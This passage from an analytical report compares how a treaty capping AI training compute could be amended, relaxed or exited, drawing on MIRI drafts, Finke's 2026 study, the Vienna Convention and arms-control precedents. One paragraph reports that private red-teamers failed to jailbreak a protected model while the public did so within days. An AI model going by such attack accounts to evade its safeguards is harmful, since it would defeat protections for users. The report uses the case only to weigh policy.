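MIRI's team has published two quite different proposals for how a treaty could be changed. Under the draft that accompanied the 2025 book If Anyone Builds It, a third of the parties would have to support considering an amendment, and all of them would have to accept it. However, a proposal recommended by the Executive Council would count as approved unless a party rejected it within 90 days. The 15-member council could change technical definitions and methods by majority vote. A conference would review the treaty every three years.

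The 90-day rule closely resembles the procedure for technical changes under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the book draft seems to apply it to amendments of every kind. A government that missed the deadline could end up accepting a change to the treaty's basic purpose. Few legislatures could debate such a change in 90 days. Governments would probably reject proposals automatically to gain time, and one rejection would be enough to stop a change.

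The November 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues dropped the unanimity requirement. Under its Article XIV, an amendment takes effect as soon as the Executive Council agrees to it by consensus, which initially requires only the United States and China to agree. The council must send proposed amendments to the other parties with an explanation, but those parties have no vote. The article keeps the conference every three years and invites every party, but gives the conference no power to decide. Scher and colleagues comment that major revisions "require substantial support from the parties", which seems inconsistent with a rule that initially requires the support of only two.

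Article III sets a separate procedure for changing the thresholds. The head of the technical body can change the FLOP thresholds, the hardware limit or the boundaries of banned research immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either Council member can refuse approval.

This is much faster than any of the older procedures:

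| Procedure | Shortest normal time | Who can stop a change | Position of a state that disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | About a year | More than a third of those voting, or half of either group of countries | Bound |
| Tacit acceptance in shipping | About two years, including notice | More than a third of the parties, or those with half the tonnage | Not bound if it objects in time |
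| Technical change, Chemical Weapons Convention | About a year | After an objection, more than a third of those voting | Bound |
| MIRI book draft, technical change | None stated | A majority of the 15 council members | Bound |
| MIRI paper, emergency change | Immediate | The United States or China, after 30 days | Bound |

If Ho's best guess is right, a year is just short enough to keep up with the drift, provided the parties cut the cap tenfold each time. If MIRI's median is right, the cap would already be too high on the day each cut took effect.

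Article III of the paper's draft treaty lets the technical body "propose" non-urgent changes, while Article XIV lets it make them, subject to a veto. If the United States did not reply to a proposal, the change would fail under Article III but stand under Article XIV. The draft also does not stop the head of the technical body from reissuing an emergency change every 30 days, which would make the council's approval pointless. Both problems would be easy to fix in a sentence.

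### For and against delegation

The main argument for delegating threshold changes is speed. If a cap needs to fall every year and ratification takes two to six years, ratification is too slow. States still consent under delegation, because each accepts the procedure when it joins and can read its limits beforehand. The people who see the reports and test results are also better able than a legislature to notice a sudden advance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. A comparable advance could make a cap obsolete between two annual meetings.

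However, choosing a cap is only partly a technical decision. Experts who agreed on all the evidence could still defend any rate between 2 and 50, and the figure they chose would decide which companies could keep training. A legislature that approved a cap of 10^24 FLOP might not have approved one of 10^22. The problem is worse for parties outside the council, because they have no vote.

When a majority changes a treaty limit against some members' wishes, those members may opt out or leave, as happened with whaling. Under the 1946 whaling convention, three-quarters of the members voting can change catch limits, and a member that objects within 90 days is exempt from the change. In 1982, members voted 25 to 7 to set all commercial catch limits to zero. Norway objected and still hunts whales legally. Japan objected, dropped its objection under American pressure, and left the convention in 2019.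 The majority greatly reduced whaling, but it could not bind the states that most wanted to continue.

American courts may also decline to enforce limits that treaty parties set in later decisions. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged an Environmental Protection Agency rule on methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol had ended most uses in developed countries by 2005 but let the parties agree on exemptions for critical ones. The group argued that the rule allowed new production in breach of conditions the parties had set in later decisions. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled that those decisions were political commitments, not law it could enforce. It reasoned that treating them as law would mean Congress had handed lawmaking to an international body, which would raise serious constitutional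 problems.

If the Executive Council lowered the cap to 10^23 FLOP, an American developer could therefore argue that the old figure still applied in the United States. But the ruling concerned only decisions about exemptions, whereas the Clean Air Act expressly includes adjustments in its definition of the protocol. The act also requires the agency to issue new regulations if the protocol's phase-out schedule becomes stricter. Congress could copy this by ordering the Commerce Department to put each lower cap into a regulation within, say, 30 days. An American official would then make the rule under an American statute, which should satisfy most of the court's concerns.

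The parties could also delegate less by writing a declining cap into the treaty, for example one that falls by two-thirds each year unless they agree otherwise. Legislatures would see the whole schedule before approving it, and the cap would keep falling even if the council deadlocked, whereas a fixed cap would become more permissive in effect. However, the schedule would depend on a guess about g. If g were actually 10, a cap that fell threefold a year would still become about three times more permissive each year, so the parties would also need a procedure for adjusting the schedule.

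### Different majorities for tightening and loosening

Under the MIRI paper's proposal, both council members must agree to any lasting change to the cap, up or down. This protects against a sudden relaxation, and Scher and colleagues present it as a defence against short-term pressure. But a cap can also weaken over time if it is left unchanged, and then a government that wanted a weaker limit would only have to block every proposal to lower it.

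Setting the cap too high is also worse than setting it too low. The parties can raise a low cap after losing useful models for a while, but if a high cap lets a developer train a dangerous model, lowering it again won't undo that. Barnett points out that the weights of the largest openly published models take up only about a terabyte, so nobody could be sure that every copy was gone. Even a short relaxation could matter, because 100,000 H100s could perform about 10^26 FLOP in 30 days, a hundred times the MIRI cap. Article III should therefore limit emergency changes to reductions, which it does not do now.

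This is a good argument for making the cap easier to lower than to raise. American ozone law has a similar asymmetry, since it requires new regulations only when the Montreal Protocol becomes stricter.

The objection to tightening the cap is that it would not affect everyone equally. Each cut would help preserve the American lead, so China could suspect the United States of using safety as a pretext. If the cap could only go down, some states might refuse to join. A very low cap would also start to affect universities and small companies whose work has nothing to do with superintelligence.

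In a council of two, a majority has to be unanimous, so lowering the majority needed for tightening would change nothing. The parties could instead let a cut proposed by the technical body stand unless both governments rejected it. The World Trade Organization uses this kind of rule for rulings in trade disputes, which take effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. To make the rule tolerable, the treaty could limit such cuts to a factor of ten a year and require an amendment for any cut below a stated floor. Raising the cap would need the approval of both governments, in addition to any conditions the treaty set for lifting it.

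China might still refuse, because it would give up its veto over the change most likely to hurt it. As a fallback, the treaty could let either government block a cut but require it to publish its reasons and the test results it relied on. That would not stop the drift, but it would make deliberate obstruction easier to see.

### Parties that reject an amendment

If a treaty has no amendment procedure, Articles 39 to 41 of the Vienna Convention supply one. Article 39 lets the parties amend a treaty by agreement. Under Article 40, every party must be notified of a proposed amendment and may take part in negotiating it. The amendment binds only the parties that accept it.

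Suppose states A, B and C have joined a treaty that caps training compute at 10^24 FLOP. A and B accept an amendment that lowers the cap to 10^23, and C refuses. The cap is now 10^23 between A and B, but remains 10^24 between C and either of them. C can legally train a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and A cannot object, even though A's own developers may not do the same. If a fourth state, D, joins later without stating a preference, it is bound by the lower cap toward A and B and by the original cap toward C.

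Many treaties work tolerably well when divided in this way, but a compute cap would not if C were a critical state, because C would gain on the others for as long as they complied. Miotti's draft could be divided in the same way. It provides for yearly reviews but gives the parties no way to decide on a change until they have created a new agency, so the default rules would presumably apply until then.

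Article 41 covers changes that some parties want to make only among themselves. If the treaty does not address the question, they may make such changes provided that they notify the other parties, do not affect the others' rights or burdens, and do not undermine the purpose of the treaty as a whole. A and B could therefore agree on a stricter cap for themselves, but they could not use Article 41 to allow each other runs of 10^25 FLOP, because the other parties joined to prevent such runs.

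Negotiators can avoid having members bound by different versions of a treaty by making an amendment binding on everyone once enough states have accepted it. Amendments to the UN Charter bind all members once two-thirds of them, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, have ratified them. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency also uses a two-thirds rule, and it lets a member withdraw if it cannot accept an amendment. In a compute agreement, the choice between accepting an amendment and leaving would put pressure on small states but almost none on the United States or China, because the treaty could not survive without them.

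### Why states have supplemented the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and has never been amended. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the votes of a majority of all the parties, including all five recognised nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's board at the time. The same combination must then ratify it, so any one of about three dozen governments could block it. An amendment that enters into force binds only the states that have ratified it.

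The substance of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an even greater obstacle to amending it. The treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons, while the rest agreed to go without them in return for peaceful technology and a promise of disarmament talks. If one government proposed an amendment to strengthen inspections, others would demand a deadline for disarmament, so most governments have preferred to leave the treaty unchanged.

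States have added to the inspection system under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty instead of amending the treaty. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was checking only the sites Iraq had declared. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. Each state decides whether to conclude one, and more than 140 have done so. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt have not. Iran applied its protocol provisionally from 2016, under the nuclear deal, and stopped in 2021, when other governments most wanted the access it provided.

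Scher and colleagues describe the treaty's review conferences, held every five years, as another way of adapting it. The conferences can agree on political commitments but cannot change anyone's legal obligations. Their record is mixed, and those of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document.

A compute agreement could use this method for inspections, because each additional state that accepts stricter checks makes the others somewhat safer. The method is less suitable for lowering the cap. Willing states could sign a supplementary agreement to do so, but a government that hoped to overtake them would have good reason not to join. If the treaty kept its numerical limits in an annex with a separate amendment procedure, the parties could change them without renegotiating the rest.

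## Time limits, relaxation and withdrawal

Procedures for adjusting a compute cap are designed for parties that still want one. Research may make larger models safe, or one government may decide that the cap does more harm than good. The terms for ending or leaving a cap also affect who joins, because governments are wary of promises they cannot escape and of partners who can leave at any time.

### Five ways a limit can end

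| Route | What triggers it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | A date set in the treaty | The treaty ends for every party |
| Relaxation | A condition set in the treaty | The cap rises or disappears, but the rest of the treaty can continue |
| Withdrawal | One state's notice | That state leaves and the others remain bound |
| Suspension after a breach | Another party's serious violation | Some or all obligations pause, but the treaty still exists |
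| Termination by consent | Agreement of all the parties | The treaty ends for every party |

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a treaty to end, or a party to leave it, either as the treaty provides or at any time if all parties consent. The parties could therefore agree to abolish a cap even if they had promised to keep it for 50 years. If a treaty has only two parties, withdrawal by one ends it. The MIRI draft would have more parties, but its Executive Council would initially have only two members, the United States and China. If the United States left before the council expanded, China would govern the remaining parties alone.

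Most treaties let a state leave. Laurence Helfer, quoted in Opinio Juris' *In Praise of Treaty Denunciations* (2005), defines exit clauses as giving a state a lawful, public way to end its obligations without the other parties' consent, often just by giving notice. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found withdrawal clauses in 70% of a sample of agreements and escape clauses, which let a state set aside an obligation without leaving the treaty, in 19%. Only 13 agreements, about 6% of the sample, had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or time limit. In the same book's opening chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent*, Koremenos reports that more than 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones had an end date.

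Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a state may not withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless it shows that the parties intended to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. It must then give at least 12 months' notice. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the UN covenant on civil and political rights, which has no exit clause, and the UN replied that it could not leave unless every other party agreed. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, knew of no international instrument that expressly forbids withdrawal, so a compute cap that forbade it would be very unusual.

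### Finke's comparison of relaxation conditions

Drafters of compute caps have written much more about the limits than about how to lift them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at eight groups of earlier treaties and found that none specified conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. He then compared the options for a compute cap, on these assumptions:

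- China and all the members of NATO join. Some outsiders have a much smaller, but not negligible, capacity to develop frontier AI.
- The treaty limits training compute much as the MIRI draft does, and the parties raise the limit in steps.
- No party can switch off another's chips, so states comply mainly to protect their reputations.
- American models remain about seven months ahead of China's.
- Governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, but also expect unrestricted AI to raise economic growth substantially.

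The assumption about fear is the most demanding. Finke supports it with a 2023 statement on extinction risk that many leading figures in AI signed. Those signatures are poor evidence of what governments believe, although he is probably right that governments willing to negotiate a cap would be unusually worried.

He judges each condition by four criteria, which he ranks in this order of importance:

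1. Accuracy: whether the condition tracks the real risk, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper or opponents of AI try to keep it from being met.
2. Preservation of sovereignty: how much freedom states keep to change their minds.
3. Verifiability: whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met.
4. Precedent: whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

His grades for seven types of condition are:

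| Type of condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
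| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions left for later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

These grades are Finke's own judgment, and some are debatable. He calls the precedent for having no condition low in his text but grades it medium in his table. If high, medium and low count as 3, 2 and 1, and the four criteria are weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1 in his order, preparedness comes first with 23 points and the absence of incidents second with 21. Yet he considers the absence of incidents only weak evidence, since incidents under a cap would involve the models it permits and reveal little about larger ones. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause incidents on purpose. One database he cites recorded 370 incidents in 2025, so the treaty would need to set a tolerable level of harm. Governments could also argue about whether an AI system or its user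 had caused the harm.

A global development project would replace competing companies with one shared effort that could proceed more cautiously. Finke points out that if the treaty required a particular state to take part, that state could keep the cap in place by staying out.

He also mistakenly classes relaxation conditions as treaty reservations. A reservation is one state's exception for itself, whereas a relaxation condition is part of the treaty and applies to everyone.

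### What progress would have to show

Preparedness is the only type to which Finke gives a high grade for accuracy. It covers both research on making AI safe and society's ability to cope with its effects. He suggests several ways to measure it, without endorsing any of them as sufficient:

- A council of experts could estimate the chance of catastrophe over, say, 25 years with and without the cap.
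- Researchers could prove mathematically that a system satisfies safety requirements.
- Paid testers could try to make a capable model produce harmful output and fail.
- Researchers could break down a model's computation into intelligible parts that explain all its outputs.
- Governments could publish plans for job losses and international instability.

Adversarial testing can be a misleading condition for lifting a cap, even when the test looks strict. In one case that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a protected model, and none found a way to get harmful output on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty had lifted its cap after the private test, the parties would have learned of the mistake within a week, but a developer might already have started a much larger training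 run.

A cap also prevents researchers from gathering some of the evidence they would need to lift it. They can test safety methods on permitted models, but the parties want to know whether those methods work on models that the cap prohibits. The gradual increases that Finke envisages would help, because the parties could examine each new generation of models before allowing the next. If they raised the cap threefold at a time, for example, they would still have to extrapolate at each step, but only to models trained with up to three times as much compute as the previous cap allowed.

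### Five years or no end date

Finke recommends that the parties impose the cap first and decide later on the conditions for relaxing it. During the first five years, a new organisation would work out conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would then decide whether to accept them and, if they could not agree, could extend the agreement for two years or terminate it. He borrows the idea from the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research and left binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke puts the limits first because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned.

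The plan would let governments sign an agreement before they settle what safe AI means. But it relies on the one type of condition that Finke could not grade for accuracy, his most important criterion, because its accuracy depends entirely on what the new organisation proposes. He also doesn't say what happens if the parties can agree on neither an extension nor a termination. Since he writes that the agreement "should end after 5 years", it would presumably lapse, so a government that wanted to end the cap would only have to reject every proposal. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of parties decide if unanimity looks unlikely, but that group would almost certainly include the United States and China, and either could still block an extension.

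Scher and colleagues propose an agreement of unlimited duration instead. They accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk considerably compared with the present race, but they doubt that it would be enough and think a halt might have to last for decades. Their suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions are:

- a strong field of research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), with a record of solving problems over several years;
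- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and the spread of dangerous systems;
- a globally monitored development project that proceeds cautiously.

Governments might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. These are vaguer than the conditions in Finke's list, and the MIRI draft's article on duration, Article XV, does not include them. In practice the restrictions would end when the Executive Council agreed to amend them, regardless of how much progress researchers had made.

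A cap with an end date lapses if any government whose agreement is needed for an extension refuses to renew it, while a cap without one stays in force if either the United States or China refuses to lift it. Scher and colleagues reason that leaders can shorten a long halt if it proves unnecessary. This argument is good if both governments remain open to evidence, but weaker if one of them benefits from the halt for other reasons, such as preserving a lead or limiting a rival's economic growth. Permanence is still the safer default for someone who thinks a single dangerous training run could do irreversible harm, but it makes the terms of withdrawal more important, since a government that cannot get the cap lifted may decide to leave.

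### How much notice

Arms control treaties usually let a party leave if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The notice they require varies:

| Agreement | Duration | Notice of withdrawal | States that have used the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months | None |
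| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Unlimited | 90 days | None |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, later made indefinite | 3 months | North Korea, disputed |
| Nuclear ban treaty, 2017 | Unlimited | 12 months, longer during an armed conflict | None |
| Finke's proposal | 5 years, renewable for 2 | 4 months | |
| MIRI draft | Unlimited | 12 months | |

Finke gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice period as six months, but Article X of that treaty requires three.

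His own figure of four months is based on a scenario in which a non-party acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The parties should be able to leave in time to stay ahead. He chose four months because developers have completed one frontier facility in about that time, although the fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt data centre is 12 months.

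On that figure, if the parties noticed the site after two months of construction and gave notice at once, they would be free of the agreement two months after the site opened. A gigawatt could power about 700,000 H100s, assuming 1.4 kilowatts each with cooling and networking. At 40% utilisation, those chips could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about 41 days, so the non-party would finish nearly three weeks before the parties could start. If construction took 12 months, parties that gave notice at the same point would be free six months before the site opened.

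The scenario also applies only if the cap is high. If the cap were 10^24 FLOP, the site would reach it in an hour. A non-party could reach that cap with 1,000 H100s in an ordinary building, so there would be no construction period for others to observe. But it would then have only the kind of model that the parties already have, so they would have less reason to hurry. Finke also assumes that acquiring the chips puts the non-party on roughly equal terms with the leaders, although it would also need skilled researchers and good data.

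A short notice period is also dangerous because it gives the remaining parties little time to respond to the state that is leaving. That state would already have its chips, and with 100,000 H100s it could exceed 10^24 FLOP within seven hours of its obligations ending. The others would therefore have little warning beyond the notice period.

The two purposes conflict less than they seem to. If a non-party threatened all the parties, they could agree to raise the cap together, possibly within days, and keep the inspections in place. A party would need to withdraw only if the others refused. It therefore seems better to provide for a fast joint response to non-parties and a longer notice period for withdrawal.

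Research on treaties also points towards longer notice. Finke places four months at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements from Koremenos and Nau's study of exit clauses, *Exit, No Exit* (2010), so roughly seven in ten were longer. A compute cap has an enforcement problem, because each state gains by breaking its promise while the others keep theirs. According to Helfer, Koremenos found in later work that treaties addressing such problems are more likely to have longer notice periods.

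A long notice period may also attract members. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) summarises the theory that an exit clause insures a state against changed conditions, while a long notice period protects it from a partner's sudden departure. This theory is about treaties in general, but arms control negotiators have often chosen short periods, perhaps because they expected governments to want to leave quickly when their security was at stake.

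### Leaving under the MIRI draft

The draft treaty published with If Anyone Builds It has nearly the same withdrawal article as the later paper. A party must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, help certify that it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI systems after it leaves. It must either move its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making machines out of its territory and place them under approved control, or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it can still face Protective Actions, such as sabotage or air strikes, like any other non-party.

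A state that obeyed these terms would gain very little by leaving:

| | As a party | After leaving as the draft requires |
|---|---|---|
| Large chip clusters | Allowed at monitored sites | Removed or destroyed |
| Running existing models on its own large clusters | Allowed | Impossible |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval | Impractical without large clusters |
| Buying AI chips from parties | Allowed | Prohibited or tightly restricted |
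| Inspections and membership duties | Required | Ended |
| Protective Actions | Possible | Possible |

A state that destroyed its chips and withdrew would escape inspections and the direct ban on research, but could do little with that freedom. A government that believed a non-party was about to overtake it would have even less reason to destroy its chips first. Only a state with no interest in advanced AI would therefore use the article's right to withdraw. A state that wanted to train larger models would do better to stay and cheat, or to announce its withdrawal and keep the chips.

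The duty to give up chips would bind a withdrawing state throughout the notice period, since it would still be a party. Withdrawal would not erase a breach because, as Helfer notes, the Vienna Convention releases a departing state only from further performance. Under the current draft, a state that kept its chips until its last day as a party would owe reparation, but it might argue that it no longer had to hand them over. Helfer also notes that many investment treaties continue to protect existing investments for 10 to 20 years after they end. Negotiators could write a similar clause so that the duty outlasted membership.

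Enforcement would be much harder in practice. A small state that imported all its chips might give in to sanctions, but nobody could make the United States dismantle its data centres without risking a war. During its notice period, the United States would also keep one of the two votes on the Executive Council, which must approve whoever takes control of the chips. The United States could therefore reject every proposed custodian, and the only lawful option left would be to destroy the chips.

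Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their certification requirement goes beyond the precedents they found. They suggest stronger mechanisms that negotiators could add:

- The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that permanently disable the chips.
- New chips could need regular approval from several parties to keep working.
- States could place important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew.

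Any of these controls would do more than a promise to cooperate, but they would also let a rival disrupt a state's hospitals, banks and armed forces if those depended on the same chips. Regular approval seems the least dangerous, since a mistaken refusal could be reversed. Finke assumes that states will have no such controls, which is one reason he would let them leave fairly easily. He expects states to be more likely to violate the agreement if they cannot leave it lawfully.

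### The American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty resembled a compute cap in that two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, limited a technology that either might have wanted. They restricted missile defences so that neither could hope to launch a nuclear attack and block the response.

On 13 December 2001, President George W. Bush gave Russia six months' notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In a statement that Finke quotes, he said the treaty hindered the development of defences against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". The United States left largely because of what states outside the treaty might do, even though Russia had not broken it. Finke would include an exit clause in a compute cap for the same reason.

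Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, called the decision a mistake, but Russia had no legal way to stop it. The treaty let each party withdraw "if it decides" that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and the MIRI draft uses the same words. A state invoking such a clause must act in good faith and point to events related to the treaty's subject, but it alone decides whether those events jeopardise its supreme interests. The day after the treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a nuclear arms reduction treaty that had not entered into force.

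The notice period worked fairly well because missile defences take years to build. American contractors began work on a site in Alaska within days of the treaty's end, and the first interceptors arrived there in 2004, so Russia had plenty of time to adapt. A government that left a compute cap with its data centres intact would not need to spend years building before it could exceed the cap.

The United States had also announced in 1972 that it might leave if the two sides failed to agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years. This unilateral statement gave the Soviet Union warning but did not bind it. Parties to a compute cap could similarly declare in advance which events they would treat as extraordinary, such as a non-party completing a run above the cap. A definition agreed by all parties would be better still, because it would make a pretext easier to recognise.

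### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a time limit because some states without nuclear weapons, including Italy and West Germany, did not want to renounce them permanently. Article X required a conference after 25 years to decide whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. A majority of the parties could make that decision for all of them, without new ratifications.

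In May 1995 the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely without a vote. To secure the extension, the nuclear powers and their allies accepted stronger review conferences, a set of disarmament principles and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Governments without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse, and many have since complained that the nuclear powers did not keep their commitments. A dispute over the Middle East proposal was the main reason the 2015 review conference failed.

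A majority vote would avoid the main weakness in Finke's plan, since one government could no longer end the cap by refusing to extend it. The United States and China would probably want their own votes to be essential, in which case either could still end the cap alone. But a majority vote would still prevent smaller parties from holding up an extension. The approaching deadline would also give those parties a chance to demand access to AI or more seats on the council. They should get such promises written into the extension itself, not into a separate resolution.

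North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the treaty in March 1993, after a dispute over inspections, but suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, citing hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and claimed that it needed to give only the one remaining day of notice. Helfer notes that under the Vienna Convention a state may revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect. If North Korea had revoked its notice in 1993, it needed to give another three months' notice in 2003. If it had only suspended the notice, its claim was stronger, although the treaty does not provide for suspension.

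The other parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have never settled whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid, so some counts put the treaty's membership at 190 and others at 191. In 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, the Security Council imposed sanctions and demanded that the country retract its withdrawal. Scher and colleagues cite those unsuccessful sanctions as precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty.

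A compute agreement could avoid the dispute about timing by requiring a state that cancels or suspends its withdrawal notice to start the full notice period again before it can leave. It should also require a departing state to explain its reasons to every party and to the Security Council, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Under the MIRI draft, a state has to notify only the agreement's technical body and is not expressly required to give reasons.

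### Suspension after a breach

A party that believes another has cheated can invoke Article 60 of the Vienna Convention instead of an exit clause. The article allows parties to respond to a material breach, meaning a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. That would include a secret training run above the cap but not a report filed two days late.

In a two-party treaty, a state injured by a breach may terminate the treaty or suspend all or part of it. If the treaty has more parties, the others can unanimously suspend or end it, for the violator alone or for everyone. A party especially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any innocent party may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, and lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example. A large enough violation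 of a compute cap would probably meet that test, so if China secretly trained a model with 10^26 FLOP, the United States could suspend its compliance towards all the parties.

Suspension is more flexible than withdrawal because the treaty survives and the parties can resume it. But the injured state must normally notify the others and wait three months, except in cases of special urgency. If mistaken intelligence led it to suspend the cap over a breach that never happened, its own training runs above the cap would be violations. The Iran deal's snapback reduced this risk by setting out a procedure in advance.

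In February 2019 the United States accused Russia of deploying a missile banned by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, suspended its own obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia denied the charge and suspended the treaty too. Neither government returned to compliance before the notice expired. The same could easily happen with a compute cap if each side claimed to be responding to the other's violation.

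### Whether a breakthrough would excuse a party

Article 62 of the Vienna Convention lets a state withdraw from a treaty or end it after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if:

- the parties did not foresee the change;
- the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent;
- the change radically transforms the extent of the obligations still to be performed.

A state may not rely on a change that it caused by breaking the treaty.

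Courts apply these conditions strictly. In 1997 Hungary argued before the International Court of Justice that political change and new environmental knowledge had released it from a treaty with Slovakia to build dams on the Danube. The Court replied that advances in environmental knowledge had not been completely unforeseen, and that articles in the treaty let the parties take account of them.

An argument based on an algorithmic breakthrough would probably fail for the same reasons. The MIRI draft has a fast procedure for changing thresholds because its drafters expect algorithms to improve, and Scher and colleagues discuss new methods that might need far less compute. A state could answer that the parties expected a threefold improvement each year, not a thousandfold one overnight. This is a reasonable argument about foresight, but it would not satisfy the last condition, because the state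 would still have the same obligation to refrain from training above 10^24 FLOP, even though that restraint would no longer provide much safety.

A state would have a somewhat better case if a non-party caught up. Finke considers this a likely way to satisfy Article 62, and a government could plausibly say that it accepted the cap only because nobody outside the treaty could overtake it. But the parties would find it hard to claim that they had not foreseen this, because Finke's proposal contains a withdrawal clause written for it and the MIRI draft has export controls and Protective Actions to prevent it. In a case over Icelandic fishing limits, the International Court of Justice also held that a change must make performance "something essentially different from that originally undertaken". The cap would still require the same performance even if obeying it had become dangerous.

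Article 62 is therefore a poor substitute for an exit clause, and a state with an exit clause would rarely need Article 62. The article matters most when a cap has no right of withdrawal. Finke would prefer such a cap if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. If the parties misjudged that chance, they could raise or end the cap only by agreement. A party that failed to persuade the others would have to fall behind or break the treaty, unless the treaty already provided for relaxing the cap if a non-party developed frontier AI.

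## How shifts in power affect renegotiation

A government that dislikes its position under a compute cap can threaten to leave unless the other parties offer better terms. The threat becomes more credible as the government needs the agreement less. Negotiators can allow for this by setting dates for renegotiation in advance. Fixed dates make a cap easier to agree on, but the cap also becomes easier to break as each date approaches.

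### Short terms as a trial period

The case for short terms comes mainly from the political scientist Barbara Koremenos. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), she argued that states often can't know in advance how an agreement will divide the gains between them. A short first term lets them find out before they commit for longer.

Suppose a compute cap is worth 100 points a year to two governments together, while each would have 40 without it. The 100 points will be split 70–30, but neither government knows which of them will get the larger share. If the terms were permanent, the loser would get 30 points a year, ten fewer than with no cap, so it would have good reason to break the agreement. If the first term lasted two years, the loser would give up 20 points in total. It could then insist on an even split, since the winner would still prefer 50 points a year to 40. With an even split,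 the loser would recover its losses in two more years.

A trial period works only if the parties can learn from experience. Koremenos calls changes in outcomes that the agreement did not cause "noise", and the more noise there is, the less the parties can learn. Under a compute cap, there would be a lot of noise. If Chinese models gained on American ones during the first term, the cause might be the cap, better training data or a new chip factory.

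Renegotiation also has to be easy enough to repeat. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos tested a random sample of agreements and found that states use fixed terms more when uncertainty is high, and less when such terms are burdensome. A council of two could renegotiate easily, but a two-year cycle would be unworkable if every new two-year term needed 67 votes in the US Senate.

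The 1962 International Coffee Agreement, described in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019), illustrates the theory. It gave exporting countries quotas to raise and steady the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African producers were growing quickly and wanted flexibility. A limited term let both groups sign. They revised the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%.

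She concludes that a short agreement can be a more serious commitment than a permanent one that requires little. A five-year compute cap would require more than a permanent declaration about responsible AI. But the comparison with coffee is limited, because if a country exported too much coffee one year, the others could make it export less the next, whereas a state that trained a forbidden model at the end of a term would still have the model.

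Learning can also end an agreement. Bowen, Lammert and Levkun (2025), in *Dynamics of Risky Agreements*, model a deal that favours one party, but neither knows which at the start. Either can leave at any time. Parties join while they are hopeful and leave once convinced that the deal favours the other side. Vague terms can make such a deal last longer because they slow the learning. In Koremenos's account the disappointed party renegotiates instead of leaving, so the outcome depends heavily on whether the winner will share its gains. Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, argue that states renegotiate investment treaties after learning what their commitments entail, which is somewhat encouraging.

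### Holding out for better terms

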